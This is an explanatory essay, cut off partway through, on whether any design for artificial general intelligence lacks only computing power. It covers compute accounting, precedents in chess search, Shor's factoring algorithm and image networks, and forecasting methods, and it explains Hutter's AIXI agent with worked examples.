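# Do designs for artificial general intelligence exist that lack only computing power?

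## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about how far off it is, and part of the disagreement is about what stands in the way. Someone may already have worked out how to build it, with the size of the computers as the only obstacle, or a necessary idea may be missing, in which case even the largest computer wouldn't help until someone had it. The question is whether anyone today has a design for AGI that lacks only computing power and is detailed enough for a competent team to carry out without further invention.

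The answer matters most for forecasting. If a design exists but would take a thousand times more computation than the largest training run so far, we can estimate how long it will take to close the gap. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a thousandfold gap closes in a little over four years; at threefold a year, it takes a bit over six. These estimates are rough because the growth depends on continued supplies of money and electricity. If the design lacks an idea, there is no such trend to extrapolate, and forecasters can only guess from how often ideas of similar importance have appeared in the past.

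*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, describes models that project when the available computation will reach some anchor, typically an estimate of what the human brain does. These forecasts depend heavily on the assumption that someone will know how to use the computation when it arrives. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, splits forecasting into two parts: how much computation there will be at a given time, and how it will translate into abilities. The paper describes the first part as more tractable, because the supply of computation has grown fairly steadily for a decade or longer. The question of whether a design exists belongs entirely to the second part, which the paper describes as hard to answer.

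### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book defines an AGI fairly loosely, as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, gives this history.

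Current definitions of AGI vary, and Sarma and colleagues call it "a family of related concepts" rather than a single threshold. They define it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. OpenAI's Charter has a similar definition but also requires that the systems be "highly autonomous". Genewein and colleagues leave out economic value and define an AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks.

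Burnell and colleagues try to make the human comparison measurable. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile shows the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. They say a system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work. A system could therefore meet Genewein and colleagues' standard by reaching the median on most cognitive tasks, yet fall short on this profile because it scored below the median on learning. The two papers come from the same laboratory and share some authors.

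GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, is a real example of the same problem. One of its best-known results is on ARC-AGI-3, a test that places an AI system in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, people solve essentially all of these environments; Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. That looks a lot like learning to solve problems that were unknown when Astra was created, so there is a fair case that it meets the definition in Goertzel's book. But Astra got that score with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% on the standard version, which discards the reasoning after each move. ARC Prize, the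 organization behind the test, says that closed, rule-bound environments cannot prove AGI. The test also doesn't measure self-understanding, a term whose exact meaning is unclear.

Astra falls short of the RAND definition, as far as anyone has measured. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of human work. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) describes a later round with newer models, in which none of the six met the standard for an employee. One institute's tasks are a small sample of the economy, and its employees are presumably better at them than the average worker would be. Still, these tasks are closer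 to "economically valuable work" than a game is. Hong and colleagues say that test scores run ahead of performance on the job partly because test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train their models to the test.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, greeted Astra with the words "AGI has arrived", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. Whether that is true depends on the definition of AGI, and he did not state one. Genewein and colleagues judge today's models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. The definition also determines whether the question about designs is still open. Under Goertzel's definition, the answer is close to trivial, because OpenAI has already carried out such a design. Whether anybody knows what to build remains an open question only under stricter definitions,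 such as the ability to do most paid work or having no faculty below the median.

Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three events that people often confuse: an AI system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; businesses and the public use it widely; and it measurably changes the economy or society. A design for AGI would bear on the first event but might have very little bearing on the other two, which also depend on law, prices and habits.

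### Compute and how to count it

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can follow step by step. In many older AI programs, people wrote out the whole procedure, such as the rules for evaluating a chess position. Today's leading systems are language models, whose programmers instead specify an architecture and a training algorithm. The architecture determines how many adjustable numbers, called parameters, the model contains and how they combine with the input. The training algorithm sets the values of the parameters.

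The parameters start out random. During training, the computer takes a stretch of text and uses the parameters to calculate a probability for each word that might come next. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of words. Developers now add further stages, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm reinforces whatever worked. Running a trained model is simpler, because the computer leaves the parameters as they are and uses them to produce an answer one word at a time.

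Most designs for AGI are designs for something that learns. OpenAI's engineers completely specified GPT-3, its 2020 language model: the architecture, the training algorithm and the mixture of text. But they could not have written down the 175 billion parameters that training produced, or predicted with much confidence what the model would be able to do. A design can therefore be detailed, even complete as a set of instructions, and still leave everyone unsure whether the result will be intelligent. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that a theoretical learning algorithm should be compared with an architecture and its training algorithm together, not with a trained model, which has already absorbed its data.

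Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a system. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which Our World in Data equates with one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means floating-point operations per second, which measures a machine's speed rather than the total computation in a training run.

GPT-3 makes a convenient worked example. It has 175 billion parameters, and its training text came to about 300 billion words and pieces of words. For each of those pieces the computer performs roughly six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Multiplying the three numbers gives

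175 billion × 300 billion × 6 ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP,

or a 3 followed by 23 zeros. Running the model needs only the two operations for the prediction, so producing one word takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. GPT-3 could write some 900 billion words before the compute spent on running it caught up with the compute spent on training it.

Numbers of this size are easier to compare in orders of magnitude. One order is a factor of ten and two are a factor of a hundred, so the number of orders between two powers of ten is the difference between their exponents. The largest training run now known seems to be GPT-6 Astra's, at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. That is around three thousand times GPT-3's total, or three and a half orders of magnitude. It is more than fifty million times the total for GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series, from 2018, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale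 richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article.

The figure for Astra is an outside estimate, because the large AI companies do not publish the details of their training. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) traces it to Epoch AI, whose own overview page still lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two figures differ by a factor of about two, which hardly matters here, since some proposals for AGI call for a trillion times more compute than any existing run, or far more.

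A FLOP total can also be converted into machines and time. For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second (a round number, but a plausible one for 2026) together perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take them 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months. A run ten times larger would need ten times as many chips, chips ten times faster, or more than three years.

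### Resources, inputs and knowledge

A project can lack different kinds of things, and the most obvious are resources: chips, electricity and money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the training of Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next. The electricity needed to train the largest models is doubling every year, according to Internazionale. A shortage of resources can be severe and can last for decades, but somebody knows how to make more of what is short.

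Inputs are the data a design works on. A language model needs text, and a larger one generally needs more of it. Genewein and colleagues mention running out of high-quality data as a possible obstacle, one that developers might overcome by letting models learn from their own activity in simulations and in the real world. Brain emulation, the proposal to copy a brain into software, needs a brain scan detailed enough to show whatever the software has to reproduce. Without that scan, there would be no emulation to run, however powerful the computer.

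A project can also lack knowledge, meaning that nobody knows what to build. One way to check is to imagine giving the team all the chips and data it asks for. If it would still have to do research before starting the training run, it lacks knowledge, however impressive its proposal looks. These gaps are easy to miss because they can be hidden in a step that reads like routine engineering. For example, "Give the system a suitable goal" takes one line in a plan but might be an unsolved problem.

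Compute, inputs and knowledge are not fully separate. Compute can supply inputs when a model generates its own training data, and it can add to knowledge because researchers with more chips can run more experiments. Knowledge can also reduce the need for compute. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have since cut the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition system about threefold a year. A design's compute requirement therefore describes one way of doing the job at one date. An absurdly large requirement may be a sign that the design is missing an idea that would greatly reduce it.

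The candidates for a design that lacks only compute vary widely. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that learns about any environment it meets and acts as well as possible in it. One proposal is to simulate evolution until intelligence appears, and another is to scan a brain and run a detailed model of it. A third would use the machine-learning methods of 2020 with a trillion times more compute. Many AI companies are betting on larger versions of today's language models, while some researchers want new architectures that would supply what those models lack, such as the ability to keep learning lasting skills after training. Others hope that AI systems can do the research and find the design themselves.

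## Technologies that have a design and wait for resources

Methods for chess, code-breaking and image recognition existed years before anyone had a machine that could run them well. These cases are useful precedents for an AGI design that lacks only computing power, though they differ a good deal in how much was really missing.

### Chess

In the 1830s Americans paid to watch the Turk, a mannequin seated at a cabinet of clockwork that seemed to play chess by itself. In *Maelzel's Chess Player*, an essay published in the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. But he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that a machine can calculate because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position determines neither the next move nor the opponent's reply.

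Poe lacked the idea of search. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a chess program based on it in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The machine lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until each line of play ends in checkmate or a draw. No line can run forever, because the rules allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backwards from the endings to the current position. A position is won for the machine if it can move to another position that is won for it, and lost if every move leads to a loss. This method gives perfect play, and we can know that without running the program.

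Shannon also estimated how long the computation would take. A position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side multiplies the possibilities by roughly a thousand, and a forty-move game has about 10¹²⁰ lines. Shannon wrote that at one line per microsecond, the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years, though the paper's figures give about 10¹⁰⁶. Hsu (2025), in a set of lecture slides titled *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that today's machines are about 10⁸ times faster than the one Shannon imagined, which lowers the exponent by eight.

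A program like this is an unbounded solution, meaning that it would solve the problem if computing power had no limit. A bounded solution works on a computer that somebody can build. An unbounded solution is still worth having, because a person who couldn't solve a problem even with an infinite computer is confused about what the problem involves, as Poe was. AIXI, the mathematical ideal of an agent, is roughly an unbounded solution for AGI. But we can infer very little from an unbounded solution about when a bounded one will follow.

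For chess, the wait lasted 47 years, and Shannon lowered the goal from perfect play to a "tolerably good" game. The revised program looks a few moves ahead, scores the resulting positions (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, plus small adjustments for factors like mobility) and assumes that each side picks the best move for itself. In Shannon's example, the machine has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each. After the opponent's best replies, the moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so the machine plays the one worth +1.

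Shannon's machine scores all nine positions to find this out, but it doesn't have to. Suppose it has found that one move is worth +1, and the first reply it examines to the next move scores −7. The opponent can hold that move to −7 or worse, so the machine can skip the other two replies. If the first reply to the remaining move also scores below +1, the machine scores five positions instead of nine. Programmers worked out this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, in the decade or so after Shannon's paper. It never changes the answer. When the program looks at the best moves first, pruning cuts the number of positions to about the square root, so the same computer can look roughly twice as far ahead.

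IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined alpha-beta search with special-purpose chips, deeper search of the critical lines and a scoring formula that grandmasters helped to tune. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, so a lot of the wait was for hardware. How much is hard to say, because the amount of hardware needed kept shrinking. A review of AI forecasting by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, puts Deep Blue at about 1.5 trillion instructions a second and notes that a program called Deep Junior reached the same level in 2003 with a hundredth of that. Shannon also described a weakness that faster hardware would not fix. He wrote in Scientific American in February 1950 that the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. DeepMind's AlphaZero overcame that weakness in 2017 by learning chess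 from games against itself.

Perfect chess by exhaustive search is about as far out of reach as when Shannon described it. Ideal pruning would reduce the 10¹²⁰ lines of play to around 10⁶⁰, which is still far too many to search. This is the one chess design that lacked only computing power, and nobody has ever carried it out.

### Shor's factoring algorithm

The RSA cryptosystem, which protects much of the internet's traffic, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. In the common version, RSA-2048, this number has 2,048 binary digits, and no known method would let an ordinary computer find the primes in a reasonable time. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer do it.

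Shor's algorithm turns factoring into the search for a repeating pattern. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) works through the number 77. The algorithm picks a number at random, say 18, and finds the remainder when each of its powers is divided by 77, which gives 18, 16, 57 and so on. The remainder first equals 1 at the thirtieth power. Halfway there, 18¹⁵ leaves the remainder 43. The numbers on either side of 43 reveal the factors, since 42 shares the factor 7 with 77 and 44 shares the factor 11. This works because 18³⁰ − 1 is a multiple of 77 and equals (18¹⁵ − 1) × (18¹⁵ + 1). Neither bracket is a multiple of 77, so each must contain one of its two prime factors. If the random pick had been 15, the remainder would have first equaled 1 at the fifth power. Because five is odd, the algorithm would have to pick again. At least half of all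 picks succeed.

For a 2,048-bit number, the pattern of remainders takes too long to repeat for anyone to step through it. A quantum computer's basic units, qubits, can hold a weighted combination of all the exponents at once, and the machine computes the remainders for all of them in one pass. Reading out the result at that point would give one random remainder, which is useless. Shor's algorithm first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which cancels most outcomes and leaves those that reveal how often the pattern repeats.

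There is a proof of all this, and *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) formalizes it for a modulus of exactly 2,048 bits in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each attempt fails with probability at most 1/2, so the probability that three attempts all fail is at most 1/8.

As a plan for a machine, Shor's 1994 algorithm lacked a way to protect fragile quantum states through billions of operations. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, recall that people questioned whether large quantum computers were feasible until researchers worked out quantum error correction in 1995 and 1996. Error correction spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over a block of many unreliable physical ones and repeatedly checks them for signs of error. If the physical error rate is below a threshold, the logical error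 rate falls exponentially as the block gets wider, while in the standard scheme the number of physical qubits grows only as the square of the width.

This makes it possible to estimate how many qubits are needed to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a deliberately oversimplified estimate of 4,096 logical qubits at 729 physical qubits each, or about 3 million physical qubits. Serious estimates also count the space for moving data around and the time for each operation. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, collected earlier estimates, including those of Van Meter et al. (2009), Fowler et al. (2012), and Gheorghiu and Mosca (2019), and lowered the figure to 20 million. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, reduced it to under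 a million, and the two 2026 papers went lower still.

| Date | Estimate by | Physical qubits | Time per RSA-2048 key | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Van Meter and colleagues | 6.5 billion | 410 days | flat grid, 0.2% error rate |
| 2012 | Fowler and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.1 days | flat grid, 0.1% error rate |
| 2019 | Gheorghiu and Mosca | 170 million | 1 day | flat grid, 0.1% error rate |
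| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | flat grid, 0.1% error rate |
| 2025 | Gidney | under 1 million | under a week | same as Gidney and Ekerå |
| March 2026 | Cain and colleagues | about 102,000 | 97 days | movable atoms |
| October 2026 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits |

The drop from 20 million qubits to under a million is the most informative, because Gidney kept the hardware assumptions of 2019 and changed only the method. Researchers had widely assumed that arithmetic on a 2,048-bit number needs a register of at least 2,048 qubits. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to use fewer by computing in small pieces and keeping an approximate total, but it required hundreds of times more of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney removed most of that increase and also packed idle qubits more densely. Part of the reduction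 in qubits comes from a longer run, about five days instead of eight hours. Measured in qubits multiplied by days, the requirement fell only from about 5.9 million to 4.5 million.

Gidney saw no way to save another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. Cain and colleagues changed them by assuming atoms that lasers can carry next to one another. This permits much denser error correction but makes each step slow, and factoring one key with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms would take years. Pappalardo and colleagues instead assume cat qubits, superconducting circuits that strongly resist bit flips, one of the two kinds of quantum error. Their headline estimate assumes that each qubit goes about a century without a bit flip. The company behind the paper has reported a best average of 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. With an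 hour between flips, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits.

### Neural networks for images

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten zip codes. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and uses the same parameters at every position. It had just under 10,000 parameters, took three days to train on a workstation with about 7,300 images, and misread about 5% of new digits. Later versions went into machines that read bank cheques. But most computer vision researchers spent the next two decades on other methods.

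In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered AlexNet, a convolutional network, in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The network had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million images. The right label was missing from its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to convolutional networks.

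LeCun's 1989 network and AlexNet are recognisably the same kind of network. By a rough count, training the first took 6 or 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP and training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷, some seven million times as much. LeCun's workstation would have needed nearly sixty thousand years to train AlexNet. Krizhevsky trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Training images were scarce too, and Fei-Fei Li's group began releasing ImageNet, the collection used to train AlexNet, only in 2009.

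AlexNet did contain some newer ideas. Its units used a simpler response function, which in one of the team's tests made a small network learn about six times faster. A technique called dropout, which switches off half the units in some layers at random during training, kept the network from memorising its examples. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed how much such ideas can help by themselves when he rebuilt the 1989 network and applied modern training techniques, keeping the same data and about the same size. The error rate fell from about 4% to about 1.6%. That is a large improvement, but no such technique would have let a network of 10,000 parameters sort photographs into a thousand categories.

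The method seems to have waited mostly for compute and data, but it is much less clear that anyone could have said so in 1989. LeCun and colleagues had no proof that a larger network would work, no formula relating size to error, and no estimate of the resources needed to recognise ordinary photographs.

### Steady work, insight and readiness

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes progress by "grind", which takes a lot of hard work and money, from progress by insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Project managers estimate the length of projects tolerably well, and even video games, which involve plenty of creative work, rarely miss their release dates by a huge margin. The paper's extreme case is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, where the efforts of a great many engineers average out to a smooth curve.

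Insights are harder to predict. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In 2012, nobody could sensibly estimate when it would be proved. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. If AGI needs an insight, its date is harder still to predict, because nobody can state what the insight is about, whereas mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove.

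Armstrong and Sotala object to forecasts of the form "Moore's law, hence AI" because they skip the argument that no new idea is needed. They don't object to forecasts based on grind in general, and they think plans to emulate a human brain are among the few that make that argument convincingly.

Computer chess progressed regularly for two decades even though it needed several new ideas. MIRI notes that Ray Kurzweil's simple extrapolation of the trend in 1990 predicted almost exactly when a computer would beat the world champion, which happened in 1997. Perhaps many small insights average out, as the work of many engineers does in Moore's law. If so, the important question for forecasting is whether a field has a steady supply of modest ideas or is stuck on one big one.

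Engineers use technology readiness levels as a more formal measure of how far along a technology is. NASA developed the levels in the 1970s, and the version now in general use runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 3, a laboratory experiment has shown that the concept works. At level 6, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use. Quantum factoring is probably around level 4, where components work together in the laboratory.

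The readiness scale suits hardware better than software. It records what somebody has demonstrated, but not whether the next level needs a month of testing or a new idea. With hardware, climbing the levels usually means building a sturdier object for a harsher place. Software costs nothing to copy, so a program can go from prototype to millions of users in a day, but it can also pass every laboratory test and then fail on inputs nobody thought to try. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, who adapted the levels to AI around 2020, pointed out that a system's level depends on how general its task is. A speech recogniser might be at level 9 for a fixed list of commands and far lower for free conversation. AGI has to handle a wide range of tasks, so a high level on any single task shows little about its readiness.

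### Five tests

The three cases suggest five questions to ask of any proposal for AGI.

1. Is the proposal fully specified? Every step has to be something a programmer could write down, given a computer of any size. Shannon's search qualifies. An instruction to "choose the best move" doesn't.
2. Is there reason to expect general intelligence from it? A proof would be ideal and experimental evidence will do. In 1989 there was neither for neural networks at the scale of AlexNet.
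3. Is its compute requirement stated? A number lets us compare the need with the supply, and it exposes proposals like perfect chess, where the supply will never arrive.
4. Do smaller versions improve as predicted? If they do, the theory behind the proposal has survived some contact with the world, and the extrapolation to full size is less of a leap.
5. What is missing besides compute? It might be data, a kind of machine that nobody has built, or an idea.

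Shor's algorithm is a good test case, with factoring in place of general intelligence and qubits in place of compute. Its specification is about as complete as specifications get. Gidney includes working Python code for the arithmetic, and Pappalardo and colleagues lay out what each group of qubits does at each moment of the central operations. A theorem gives reason to expect the algorithm to work. There are also numerical estimates of the resources it requires, though Gidney and Ekerå call theirs "ballpark figures", and the history in the table above suggests treating each estimate as an upper limit for its date.

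The evidence from smaller versions is weaker. Physicists factored 15 in 2001 with a seven-qubit device, but that experiment and most that followed used circuits simplified with knowledge of the answer, so they provide little evidence about breaking RSA-2048. Results for individual components are stronger. In 2024 Google researchers enlarged an error-corrected block in two steps, and the error rate roughly halved each time, as theory predicts below the threshold. International Business Times' *Quantinuum Stock Surges* (2026) reports an error-corrected computation on the company's 98-qubit machine and a separate benchmark in which faster decoding cut the error rate from 10.8% to 0.7% per layer of operations. At 0.7%, an error would be expected within a couple of hundred layers, while breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of logical operations. Pappalardo and colleagues propose an intermediate target,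 a 512-bit problem that ordinary computers can already solve but that would test every part of the full algorithm. They estimate it would take 6,656 qubits and 21 minutes, which is beyond any existing machine.

That machine does not exist yet. Cain and colleagues report that the most advanced processors have at most a few hundred qubits. Researchers have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in a single array but have not yet computed with them. Most parts of the atomic design have worked separately, and making them work together at scale looks like long, laborious work. In the version of the cat-qubit design that needs the fewest resources, the time between bit flips would have to grow about a millionfold, which may well take an invention. Both designs lack a new kind of machine, whereas an AGI design that lacked only compute would need more of the chips that factories already make.

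Governments and companies already act as though the design will work. Gidney endorses a draft US timetable that would discourage the vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid them after 2035, arguing that security shouldn't depend on slow progress. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency urged the owners of national security systems to speed up the switch.

### The objection from hindsight

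Hindsight may make all three cases look stronger than they were. We know which gaps closed, so they look like details, but at the time they might have been fatal. LeCun's network is easy to see as a small AlexNet in retrospect, and Shor's algorithm looks like a complete design in 1994 only to someone who knows that error correction followed a year or two later. Histories of delayed success also leave out methods that waited for resources and then failed. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, set out to give computers common sense by having people enter facts and rules by hand. The plan mainly required long, tedious work, but after more than three decades and millions of entries it had produced some useful software and nothing close to general common sense.

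This objection is serious and partly correct. It is the reason to be especially careful with AlexNet, where the claim that only resources were missing rests on hindsight.

The tests don't depend on hindsight because they apply to what people had written down at the time, so the verdict can change with the date. On what was known in 1994, Shor's algorithm fails because more than the machine was missing, as sceptics said then. On what was known in 1997, it passes except on the resource requirement, for which good numbers came later. LeCun's 1989 network passes on specification but fails on the compute requirement. Shannon declared perfect chess play impractical in the same paper that described it.

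People who build a technology can also overestimate how much it still lacks. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked the participants when a program would beat the human world champion. According to MIRI, 28 of the 43 gave a year after 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Eleven of those said 2010 or later, and one said never.

The tests can still miss a gap that nobody has thought of. Asking what else is missing finds only what somebody can name, and in 1836 Poe could not have named search. Smaller versions offer partial protection, since an unknown gap will often make them fall short of the prediction, but they can miss a gap that appears only at a scale nobody has reached.

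## AIXI, a complete definition that no computer can run

Shannon could describe perfect chess because its rules are short and fixed. An AGI has to act in a world whose rules it doesn't know, and more computing power alone doesn't fix that. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Marcus Hutter points out that perfect chess becomes trivial on an unlimited computer but driving a car does not, because nobody has defined the driving problem exactly. He proposes AIXI, an ideal agent that would learn the rules of any world a computer could simulate and act in it as well as possible. He first described it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

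### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with its environment in turns, each time taking an action and receiving an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The reward can be 0 on most turns. In chess, for example, the agent might get +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 otherwise. AIXI aims to maximize its total reward over a fixed lifetime.

AIXI starts out not knowing how its world works, so its hypotheses are all the programs that could be producing what it observes. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. One might simulate a chess opponent and another the traffic in a city. The hypotheses include the real world if a computer could in principle simulate physics, which most researchers accept, although the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested otherwise.

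Each program gets a starting weight, or prior, of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and an 11-bit program gets half as much. A program's weight is the probability of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit. Ray Solomonoff proposed this prior in the 1960s as a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

AIXI then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Because each program makes definite predictions, the update just removes the programs that contradict the history and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. A program can also account for chance events by containing a list of coin flips. Ten flips make the program ten bits longer and divide its weight by 1,024, which matches the probability of those ten flips.

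The last step is planning. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts the whole agent on one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here k is the current turn and m the last one, and a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of program q, which is ℓ(q) bits long.
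- Σ(q) adds up the weights of all programs that would output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ. The early part of that sequence has already happened, so programs that got it wrong contribute nothing. U, a universal machine that can run any program, does the running.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- Each Σ(oᵢrᵢ) adds up over everything the agent might see on turn i, and each max(aᵢ) picks its best action on that turn. They alternate in the order in which things happen.
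- arg max(aₖ) is the action that gives the highest total for the current turn.

This resembles Shannon's backwards calculation in chess, with a weighted average over possible worlds in place of the opponent's best reply.

### A world with two buttons

Suppose the agent has two buttons, and only three programs are consistent with what it knows. Real programs would be far longer.

| Program | Length | Weight | Button A pays | Button B pays |
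|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1 | 0, and afterwards neither button ever pays |

The weights are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1, so the probabilities of P, Q and R are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the agent has ten presses left and always presses A, it earns 10 whichever program is true. Suppose it tries B first. If P is true, it earns nothing on that press, switches to A and earns 9. If Q is true, it keeps pressing B and earns 30. If R is true, it earns 0. The average is 2/3 × 9 + 1/6 × 30 + 1/6 × 0 = 11, which is more than 10, so AIXI presses B.

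If pressing B gives a reward of 3, only Q remains possible. If it gives no reward, that rules out Q, and the probabilities of P and R become 4/5 and 1/5. The agent then presses A, and a reward from A would rule out R.

With only three presses left, trying B is worth about 2.83 and pressing A is worth 3, so the agent keeps pressing A. AIXI explores when it expects to have enough time to benefit from what it finds, even though nobody programmed curiosity into it.

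### What the theorems prove

No agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI when the reward is averaged over all computable worlds, each weighted by Solomonoff's prior. This is nearly true by definition, since AIXI's formula selects the actions that maximize this average, and Hutter considers calling AIXI optimal "by construction".

The result about prediction is more substantial. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves that the squared errors in the agent's predicted probabilities, summed over its whole life, have an expected total of at most 0.693 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true world. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected total is at most 693 however long the agent lives, so the errors must shrink toward zero. But this covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes, so it may remain wrong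 forever about a button it never presses.

None of this proves that AIXI would do well in any particular world. Hutter gives an example with two possible worlds, in which the first action leads either to reward 1 forever or to reward 0 forever. The action that earns 1 in one world earns 0 in the other, so no agent can be sure of doing well. He presented the stronger statement, that no agent could learn or solve problems significantly faster than AIXI, as a claim he expected to be true. In 2010 Laurent Orseau showed that in some computable worlds AIXI does not act as well as possible even in the long run.

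In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter turned the average into a measure of intelligence. An agent's Legg–Hutter score is the sum of the rewards it would earn in every computable world, each multiplied by that world's weight. The score lies between 0 and 1, and AIXI has the highest possible score. The measure is attractive because it isn't tied to human abilities, but no computer can calculate it exactly, and it depends on the same weights as AIXI does.

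### Why no computer can run it, and a version that one could

AIXI's sum runs over infinitely many programs. Some of them will compute forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs. A computer can run the first thousand programs for a thousand steps each, then the first million for a million steps, and so on. Its choice of action eventually settles on one within a small margin of the best, but the computer can never determine when this has happened. Shannon's perfect chess program would finish given enough time, but AIXI would not finish on any computer, however fast.

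Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each one at most t steps of computation per turn. It works like this:

1. Before the first turn, the computer writes out every possible string up to a chosen length and checks whether it is a valid mathematical proof about some program. The proof has to show that the program never overstates the reward it can expect.
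2. The computer keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits.
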